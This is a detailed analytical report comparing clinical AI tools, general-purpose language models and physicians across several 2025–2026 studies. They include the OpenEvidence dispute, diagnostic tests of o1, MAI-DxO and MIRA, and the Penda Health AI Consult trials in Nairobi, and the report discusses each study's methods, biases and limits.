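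The *Peer Review File* also shows that the researchers tested the newest general-purpose models in February 2026 for the revised paper. The clinical tools' answers to the two public benchmarks were older, dating from September to November 2025. For the real queries, the researchers collected fresh answers from the clinical tools, which is another reason to give that test the most weight.

Another difference was that the researchers typed the questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but sent them to the general-purpose models through an API, which lets software submit questions directly. A website may add hidden instructions or shorten the answers. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API. They also declined to equalise the length and format of the answers, because these affect how useful an answer is to a doctor. That is a reasonable way to compare products,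 but it is a weaker test of the underlying systems. Leaving the format unchanged may also have weakened the blinding, since a physician who regularly uses OpenEvidence might recognise its layout.

The researchers claim less in the final paper than in the first version. They removed statistics that treated the two clinical tools and three general-purpose models as samples of their categories, and a suggestion that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become artificial.

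Neither version measured patient outcomes. The researchers agreed with the reviewer that benchmarks do not establish clinical safety. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that he sees the two tools as reference works and wouldn't necessarily expect them to affect patient outcomes. He uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors divide their questions the same way, an overall ranking is of little use to them.

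### OpenEvidence's accusation

OpenEvidence had a lot to lose from the result, since a funding round earlier in 2026 had valued it at $12 billion. Besides criticising the methods, it accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said they had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

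Even if the accusation is true, it would not by itself explain why 12 blinded physicians preferred the other answers. The dispute also shows how much independent testing depends on the companies. Researchers can test OpenEvidence on the same terms as a general-purpose model only if the company lets them use its API. Otherwise they have to use the website and face the objection that the comparison was unfair.

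### Studies that specialised tools won

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did have API access, and they reached the opposite result within weeks in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked on OpenEvidence. Physicians in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and chose the better one. They rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, with the rest tied. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and it led on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking.

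OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the study's authors worked for the company, and they set the analysis plan in advance and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check this study more thoroughly than the one in *Nature Medicine*. One weakness is that only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. Those who already had an OpenEvidence account favoured it more strongly, but those without one also preferred it.

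Each study took its real questions from users of only one of the two kinds of tool. The NYU clinicians had chosen to ask a GPT model, and the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Doctors may send each product the kind of question it handles well, which would favour the winner in each study.

Both studies used questions from HealthBench but got different results on them, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. In the *Nature Medicine* study, AI graders applying the benchmark's criteria put OpenEvidence far behind. Feng and colleagues' specialists, who directly compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, rated OpenEvidence more accurate more often than less accurate, by 14 percentage points. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two studies, or specialists may value different things from those in the benchmark's criteria. Physicians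 also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, but OpenEvidence was ahead even when its answer was the shorter one.

Low and colleagues, whose older study favoured specialised systems, had a more direct commercial interest. Most of them worked for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD, one of the systems they tested. ChatRWD answers a question by running a new statistical analysis on the records of 63 million patients. Nine physicians judged the answers to 50 questions and found 58% of ChatRWD's answers both relevant and based on evidence, compared with 24% of OpenEvidence's and between 2% and 10% of those from ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

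The researchers had chosen only questions that could be answered by comparing two groups of patients, the kind ChatRWD was built for, and the physicians knew which system had written each answer. The general-purpose models often failed because they invented references. More than 40% of the citations from Claude and Gemini could not be found in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Those models date from 2024, so their failures are a poor guide to how current models perform. ChatRWD's advantage may last longer on questions for which the researchers found no obvious published study. On these, 65% of its answers met the standard, compared with 9% of OpenEvidence's. A better language model cannot look up a result that nobody has produced, and would need access to patient records to produce it.

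Specialised tools have also done well in an academic test of safety. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians judged how much each of 4,249 possible actions would help or harm the patient. In results extending to mid-2026, following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Four retrieval-based clinical tools had the lowest rates. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Asking for more complete advice improved the general-purpose models and made the clinical tools worse, but the clinical tools still did better than the four best general-purpose models as a group.

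How systems rank can change with the task, even within one study. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested eight general-purpose models and two medical systems in Chinese. The medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, came first and second overall, but OpenEvidence was barely ahead of Kimi-K3, a general-purpose model. OpenEvidence ranked first at interpreting real laboratory reports but only seventh on short written cases that stated the question. The researchers consider it unresolved which kind of system performs better.

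### The medical knowledge inside a general-purpose model

All these studies compare products built on language models, and even the general-purpose ones were trained on a great deal of medical text. Zhao and colleagues asked 319 questions about clinical guidelines, and every system answered at least 311 correctly.

The *Nature Medicine* result therefore shows only that, in early 2026, physicians asked by one hospital system rated two clinical products below three leading general-purpose models on 100 questions. It does not show that medical knowledge is dispensable.

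## AI models against physicians on recorded hospital cases

In most of those product comparisons, physicians graded the answers but did not answer the questions themselves. Three studies published in 2026 gave AI systems and doctors the same past hospital cases, and each reported that the AI diagnosed more accurately. How much we can conclude about medicine from these results depends largely on which doctors took part and what resources they could use.

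### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training). They selected 76 patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Boston, and divided each record into three stages: triage on arrival, the emergency physician's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, the model and the two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. A list passed if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

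| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by nine patients, and at admission by two. The researchers found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. By admission, the record usually contains test results and the emergency physician's suspicions, which leaves less for a reader to work out. The two doctors differed from each other by seven patients at admission, more than the better one differed from o1. With only two doctors, a different pair could have changed the result noticeably, as Doctor B did in Babylon's study.

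The blinding worked well. One rater answered "can't tell" 84% of the time when asked whether a list came from a human or an AI, and the other did so 94% of the time. The raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so any single score is uncertain. But random disagreement affects the scores of both human and AI lists, and it is more likely to hide a real difference between them than to create one.

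The totals don't show how often the model was right when the doctor was wrong, which a hospital would want to know before using it for second opinions. At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed 51 of the 76 patients and the better doctor 42. Between them, they could have correctly diagnosed as few as 51 patients, if o1 was right about all 42 that the doctor got right, or as many as all 76, if they never misdiagnosed the same patient.

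### Internists, text and triage

The Public's Radio headline *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* is misleading, because both doctors in the test were internists, not emergency physicians. The raters were internists too. Internists spend much of their time on difficult diagnoses, so they were not weak opponents, but they have less practice than emergency physicians with patients who have just arrived, which is the stage where o1 had its largest lead. Emergency physicians might have done better there, though we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

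The doctors and o1 worked from text alone, which put only the doctors at a disadvantage, since they can usually see and question the patient. It was still a reasonable test of giving a second opinion from the record alone, which is how Brodeur and colleagues describe the task.

The hardest objection to answer is that emergency doctors are not mainly trying to name the disease. The researchers acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern who needs care first, whether to admit the patient and what to do immediately. Suppose a man has chest pain from a strained muscle. A doctor who lists a heart attack and two other dangerous conditions, rules them out and sends him home has treated him well, but the list fails a diagnosis test because it omits the strain. Another adviser could pass by naming the strain without mentioning a heart attack.

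In another of the paper's experiments, which bears more directly on this question, the researchers used teaching cases to measure what share of the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss appeared in the list made at triage. The median for o1-preview, an early version of the model from September 2024, was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the figures for attending physicians, residents (doctors still in specialist training) or GPT-4. The model gave only 18 responses, so a moderate advantage could have gone undetected, but the result does not support the idea that it was safer at triage.

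Outside doctors were nevertheless impressed. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told The Public's Radio that the technology was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". o1 is now two years old and OpenAI has since released several much stronger models, so a current model would probably be more accurate on the same records. The objections about the task and the choice of doctors apply equally to newer models.

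### Published cases and management plans

Most of the paper's experiments tested o1-preview on written cases. The largest experiment used the clinicopathological conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which present difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each, a doctor reasons aloud towards a diagnosis before learning the answer. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s. In 143 cases from 2021 to 2024, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78% of the time, and its first suggestion was correct 52% of the time. If close or helpful suggestions also count, the 78% rises to 98%. On 101 of these cases, the model did better than physicians from an earlier study, with one guess and with ten.

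The model might have read some of these cases in training, because the journal publishes them. Brodeur and colleagues compared its accuracy on cases from before and after its training cutoff. It was correct on 87 of 109 older cases (80%) and 25 of 34 newer ones (74%), a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few newer cases, memory could have added as much as 20 percentage points without the test detecting it. Still, 74% is a high score on cases the model cannot have seen.

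The widest gap between o1-preview and the doctors was in management, the choice of what to do next for a patient. The researchers used five written cases and a scoring guide that 25 physicians had agreed on for an earlier study. The median scores were 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 34% for doctors with ordinary reference works. After the researchers adjusted for differences between cases and participants, o1-preview was still 48 points ahead of the doctors with reference works, with an uncertainty range of 38 to 59 points.

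A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but three features of the test could have widened it. The doctors' scores came from the earlier study, so the raters who marked the model's answers may have been more generous than those who marked the doctors'. This kind of scoring guide gives points for each relevant consideration, and a model writes out considerations that a busy doctor would leave unsaid. The test also used only five cases, and performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on another. The result still counts against the view that AI is good only at diagnosis, although marks for a management plan measure the process of care rather than patients' outcomes.

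The model's lead was less certain on six diagnostic cases that researchers had kept unpublished since the 1990s to prevent software from memorising them. Its median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary resources. The estimated advantage was 20 points, but the uncertainty range included zero.

In another experiment, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. MetaMed's founders thought doctors could not solve this kind of problem. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's. Some of the AI's advantage may come from consistency, which also helped Goldberg's statistical copies beat the clinicians they imitated.

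Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues originally released the paper in 2024 under a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. "Superhuman" would fit the model's management scores but not its results on the unpublished cases or on the emergency patients at admission.

HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a Harvard study, published in April 2026, in which leading models were accurate about the final diagnosis but did worse at listing possible diagnoses. This is compatible with the Boston results because the two studies scored the lists differently. The Boston study passed a list of five if any entry was right, while the Harvard study used a balanced measure of accuracy, which normally penalises both missing possibilities and wrong ones.

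### How MAI-DxO works through a case

In all of these tests, the model received facts that someone else had gathered, whereas Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has to request them. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft first described the system in 2025, and *Science* published a revised study in October 2026.

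In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the AI being tested starts with a short description of the patient that does not give away the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A second AI, the gatekeeper, holds the full case report and releases only the information requested. A third AI, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the true one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. Doctors who took the test used the same gatekeeper.

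If the system orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. Refusing would hint that the test was unimportant, because the patient's own doctors presumably did the tests that mattered. But the gatekeeper has access to the whole case, so its made-up results could fit the true diagnosis more neatly than real ones would.

MAI-DxO uses one underlying language model to play five doctors who confer before each step. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes their jobs. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as results arrive. The second picks up to three tests per round, chosen to distinguish between the diseases on the list. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and points out any findings it can't explain. The fourth proposes cheaper tests that would be as informative and can veto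 expensive ones that would add little. The fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent and the test names are valid.

One case from the study shows how this can help. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, concentrated on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's gastric bypass surgery and low fruit intake. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis. GPT-5 had made the same kind of mistake as the people in Feltovich and colleagues' heart cases, who held on to an early idea that explained only part of the evidence. But the researchers chose this example, and it doesn't show how often the panel's discussion leads it to abandon a correct answer.

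At the end of each case, the researchers add up the estimated price of the visits and tests. Otherwise, a system could raise its accuracy by ordering every test. The total comes from a simulation and leaves out the pain and risk of the tests. For example, a biopsy may be much worse for the patient than a scan that costs the same.

### Accuracy and cost

For the *Science* study, the researchers used 304 cases from the same journal series that Brodeur and colleagues had used. The main results come from MAI-DxO running on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to 凤凰网, the figures were:

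| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Doctors with textbooks and the internet | 36% | $4,725 |

The panel of five solved about 13 more of the 304 cases than GPT-5 did alone. The small gain could be partly luck, but the saving of about $3,000 per case is substantial. King's team designed the panel with physicians, so it is a specialised addition. Most of the lead over the doctors came from the general-purpose model, which was already more than twice as accurate as the doctors when given a simple instruction.

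With a spending limit, the system designed work-ups that cost less than the doctors' did. KSL reports this saving for the system in general, but the standard version cost about $700 more per case than the doctors with references. The doctors were so often wrong, though, that they spent about $13,000 per correct diagnosis, compared with $6,500 for the standard version and $2,800 for the limited one.

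The researchers also used the cases of 325 emergency department patients, whose illnesses were more typical. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 80% of them and the doctors about 47%. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026), a French report, says that on these cases MAI-DxO's panel made almost no difference to accuracy or cost compared with GPT-5 alone. The panel seems to be most useful when the obvious answer is wrong, which happens more often in a journal's puzzles than in an emergency department.

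The emergency cases come from a public database of hospital records and resemble discharge summaries. A doctor who writes a discharge summary already knows the diagnosis and tends to include the facts that support it. The gatekeeper can withhold those facts until someone asks for them, but it cannot restore the irrelevant complaints and false leads that the doctor left out.

How much the panel helps also depends on the model. Begeek reports that the panel raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, from 46% to almost 69% on the difficult cases. With GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the score rose from about 72% to almost 87%. GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5. Scores on this test depend on when a system stops asking questions as well as on its medical knowledge, so a more capable model can still commit to a diagnosis too early. Stronger models have come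 out since and would probably score higher inside the panel, but the GPT-5.5 result is a reason to test them first.

Microsoft built the system, the benchmark and the comparison, just as Babylon tested its own symptom checker on cases it had selected. Unlike Babylon, Microsoft has released the code for the test. Other researchers can obtain the cases through a licence or a data agreement, so they can rerun the comparison with another model or another judge. Nori and colleagues report combined scores for the validation and test sets. Developers often use a validation set to choose between versions of a system, so including it can make the chosen version look slightly better than it is.

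### Doctors with and without a search engine

The 2025 version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* used OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year. MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at a cost of $2,397 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184, while o3 alone reached 78.6% at $7,850. The doctors solved about a fifth of the cases, but Microsoft's researchers had told them not to use search engines, reference works or AI.

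Working without references was an unusual handicap for the doctors, especially against a language model whose training in effect covered the reference works. The researchers reported two figures for doctors in the *Science* version, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives as 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources.

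Looking things up therefore reduced the gap on the difficult cases from 61 percentage points to 47. If the doctors' main difficulty had been recalling facts, a search engine should have helped more. A doctor must already suspect the right kind of disease, or know which of the patient's findings belong together, to search usefully, and GPT-5 alone missed this step in the scurvy case.

The cost comparison changed too. In 2025 the cheaper version of MAI-DxO cost 20% less per case than the doctors, which implies that they spent about $3,000. In 2026 the doctors with references spent $4,725, and the version of MAI-DxO with a spending limit cost less than half as much. MAI-DxO's own cost fell by only about $150, so the saving grew mainly because the doctors spent more. Doctors who can read about a disease may think of more tests for it, or the researchers may have changed how they priced the tests.

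### MIRA in a copy of the hospital's record system

MIRA, an AI agent from a team led by Jakob Kather at the Technical University of Dresden, had to do more of a hospital doctor's job. The team tested it on 574 past emergency cases in a closed copy of an electronic record system, where its actions could not affect real patients. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered and interpreted tests, made a diagnosis and planned treatment. According to Nature Asia, it could choose from more than 85,000 options when it acted, and a second AI played the patient, giving answers that matched the history in the clinical notes.

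The results were published in *Nature* in June 2026. TU Dresden (2026) reports that MIRA diagnosed more accurately than the physician comparison groups and that its treatment decisions were safe and followed guidelines. Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, considers this an advance on earlier research, which had mostly tested narrower tasks such as supporting a diagnosis or answering exam questions. Stronger general-purpose models have appeared since June, and an agent built on one of them might do better.

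The cases were easier than an ordinary shift in one important way, because the team had selected them by hand and each patient had one of eight diagnoses. A real emergency department also receives people with several illnesses at once and people whose vague symptoms never lead to a clear diagnosis. A system that has learned, or can infer, that only a few diseases occur in a test can succeed by telling them apart. The doctors could have benefited from this too, so it does not necessarily explain MIRA's lead, but it limits how far the lead generalizes to other patients.

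The sandbox also left out delays and shortages. In a hospital, a scan may take three hours, and a patient can get worse while waiting. The simulated patient also raises doubts, because a frightened real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. Kather (2026) includes an analysis of whether the simulated patient's answers were coherent. That can catch answers that contradict the record, but many real patients don't answer coherently.

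### Which doctors would make a fair comparison

The three studies differ in almost every feature that could favour one side.

| Study | Doctors | How the AI got its facts | Cases | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues' emergency test | Two internists reading the same text as the AI | From the record at three stages | 76 patients, chosen at random | Two internists' ratings against the true diagnosis |
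| MAI-DxO | General practitioners and general internists, each working alone | By asking a gatekeeper | 304 published puzzles and 325 emergency patients | An AI judge's comparison with the diagnosis in the case report or record |
| MIRA | Physician comparison groups | By questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests | 574 emergency patients with one of eight diagnoses | Agreement with the recorded diagnosis, and treatment guidelines |

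The main strength of Brodeur and colleagues' emergency test is that its 76 patients were selected at random, which makes them representative of that hospital, though there were too few to measure small differences. Editors, by contrast, choose the journal's puzzles because they are hard and instructive. An adviser who readily suspects rare diseases will therefore do well on them but might order many needless tests for ordinary patients. A generalist who expects common illnesses, which is sensible in a clinic, will score lower.

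The puzzles have a better source of correct answers than most tests of medical skill. Many of the conferences end with a pathologist's findings, which can show that an adviser was right where the doctor discussing the case was wrong. An emergency patient's diagnosis more often rests on what the hospital's doctors concluded.

Critics of the MAI-DxO study objected most strongly to the choice of doctors. Begeek points out that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, and none took part. Recruiting specialists would be complicated, because researchers would have to send each case to the right one, and working out who that is can be a large part of the diagnosis. A fairer test would let a generalist refer the case, consult colleagues and see the patient again a week later, and would include the cost of these steps in the doctors' total.

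The published cases already give some evidence of what doctors can do as a team. Each case has a known answer because doctors eventually found it, with all the tests, colleagues and time they needed. The medical system as a whole was therefore right about all 304 patients, while doctors working alone were right about a third of the time at best. The 100% figure isn't a fair baseline for the AI either, because the journal can only publish a diagnosis that someone made. But it shows that MAI-DxO outperformed generalists working alone, which is a much weaker claim than that it outperformed medicine as a whole.

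For some patients, the realistic alternative to an AI is a generalist working alone. Someone in a remote town may wait months for a specialist, and someone who arrives at a hospital at night may see one tired doctor. For these patients, the relevant comparison is with doctors who had a search engine, and the AI's lead over them was large. None of these studies compared the AI with the specialists at a major cancer centre, which is the comparison a patient there would need.

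The results also may not hold in other places. The patients in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency test and the database behind Microsoft's emergency cases both come from Beth Israel Deaconess, and the published puzzles come from Massachusetts General, a few miles away. Diseases, tests and ways of writing notes differ elsewhere, as hospitals in Asia found when they tried Watson for Oncology.

Microsoft's next study will be at Beth Israel Deaconess too, this time with patients in the emergency department. Patients who agree will talk to MAI-DxO in addition to receiving their normal care, and the researchers will compare its assessments with the doctors'. When the assessments differ on how urgently a patient needs treatment, the researchers will need to know what happened to that patient afterwards to tell which was right.

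## Trials with real patients in Nairobi and Boston

Those comparisons used past cases, so no patient's care depended on the AI's answers. Researchers have also tried language models in working clinics. In Nairobi, a model checked clinicians' notes during consultations, and researchers tracked the patients' outcomes. In Boston, a model interviewed patients before their appointments. The Nairobi studies compare clinicians who have a model with clinicians who don't, so they don't test whether the model would outperform a clinician.

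### How AI Consult checks a clinician's notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Clinical officers treat all kinds of illness, often without a senior colleague to ask. In January 2025 Penda added an AI tool called AI Consult to its electronic record system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

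Whenever an officer finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and moves on, the record system sends everything typed so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The accompanying instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a message that the officer has to acknowledge but can then leave the decision unchanged.

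Penda had not retrained the model for medicine, but its staff supplied some of the medical knowledge through the instructions and spent a long time adjusting the alerts. An earlier version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. During testing, the new version raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories, so Penda made it more lenient.

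In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. The model showed a yellow alert that flagged the fast heart rate in his notes and advised her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, which the model could not do, and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

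### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the last seven weeks, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

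The raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. The published figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Unless the patients who did not answer did far worse, most of the errors did not stop people from feeling better within about a week.

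Patients' reports could also be misleading. Patients who raters thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. If so, a patient pleased with an unnecessary antibiotic would appear to have been treated well.

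The physicians' ratings were also uncertain, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more often than chance. More seriously, the raters saw only the notes, which AI Consult also affected. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who examined a child's ears but didn't write it down would have looked careless. The largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking and examination errors, where the score depends heavily on what the officer writes.

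Two OpenAI models also graded the notes and found reductions in treatment errors of 22% and 19%, both larger than the reduction the physicians found. The researchers suggest this may be because clinicians had adapted their notes to a language model.

Some of the improvement may be due to Penda's management. AI Consult also ran silently for the comparison group, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, which suggests that clinicians with the tool often missed or ignored its warnings. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool individually and told them how they ranked against colleagues, and their share fell to 20%. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Visits with the tool also took longer, a median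 of 16.4 minutes rather than 13.0, and the extra time alone might have reduced mistakes.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. One patient was a young adult in the comparison group who had chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool had raised several red alerts, which were hidden from clinicians in that group. The other patient, in the AI group, was a baby with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alert. The reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new danger.

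The silent alerts provide a record of advice made before anyone knew the outcome, which MetaMed never had. With enough of them, researchers could compare the model with clinicians who had not seen its advice. Twelve reports are far too few for that, and staff file them mainly when something has gone wrong. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters, so an independent trial was the obvious next step.

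### The randomised trial

That trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in mid-2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from an alert would still know it when treating a later patient without the tool.

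Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm from problems such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing the patient's group. The panel also rated the quality of 2,000 sets of notes.

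In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the result was less common with AI Consult after the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics. For rare events such as treatment failure, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
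| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better rating for the recorded diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for a high fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

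The officers with AI Consult thus got clearly better ratings for their decisions, but their patients did not have significantly fewer treatment failures.

In the first row, failures were slightly more common with the tool, but the adjusted odds were 23% lower. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter, from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If three-quarters of patients in the tool group attend the first clinic but only a quarter of the other patients do, the overall failure rate will be about 2.4% with the tool and 1.8% without it.

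The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model. Michigan Public reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. This decrease does not appear in the raw counts and could be due to chance.

### What size of effect the trial excludes

The 95% confidence interval for treatment failure, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 45% lower odds with AI Consult to 8% higher odds. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is just outside that range.

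Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the absolute effect. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. An effect much outside that range is unlikely.

The data are also consistent with no benefit, but effects within that range could still matter. The AI cost about four cents per patient, so if it prevented five failures per 1,000, the model charges would come to about $8 per failure prevented. At that rate, Penda would have about 2,000 fewer failures across its 400,000 visits a year.

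The trial is much less conclusive about serious harm. The interval for the tool's effect on the odds of hospital admission or death runs from a 70% reduction to almost a doubling. The researchers call the tool safe because reviewers found no serious event that it had caused. But they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that finding no difference does not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

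### Why better ratings might not mean fewer failures

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. The first study found 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if errors caused every treatment failure, 13% fewer errors would probably reduce failures by only about 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to between 17 and 18. Under the trial's own planning assumptions, detecting that reduction would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 to detect a meaningful difference. The two Nairobi studies are therefore compatible, because even if the tool improved care as much as the raters thought, a trial with fewer than 10,000 patients would probably have missed the effect on recovery.

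Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure. If an officer gives an unnecessary antibiotic to a child with a cold, a physician will mark it as an error, but the child will usually get better. Other mistakes take longer than two weeks to do harm. If Njeri had missed the baby's heart defect and his cold had cleared up, his parents could have told a caller 14 days later that he was well. Untreated high blood pressure may do no noticeable harm for years.

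Officers also often did not follow the advice fully. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. If the panel was right, better use of the same tool could have helped more patients.

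However, the panel worked from the records, and an officer may have had a good reason that wasn't in them. In the first study, one clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Others asked for advice that took account of the drugs available locally. To find out who was usually right, researchers would need to know what happened to patients after disagreements. Comparing outcomes after followed and ignored alerts could mislead, as with Watson's survival figures, because whether an officer follows an alert may depend on how ill the patient looks.

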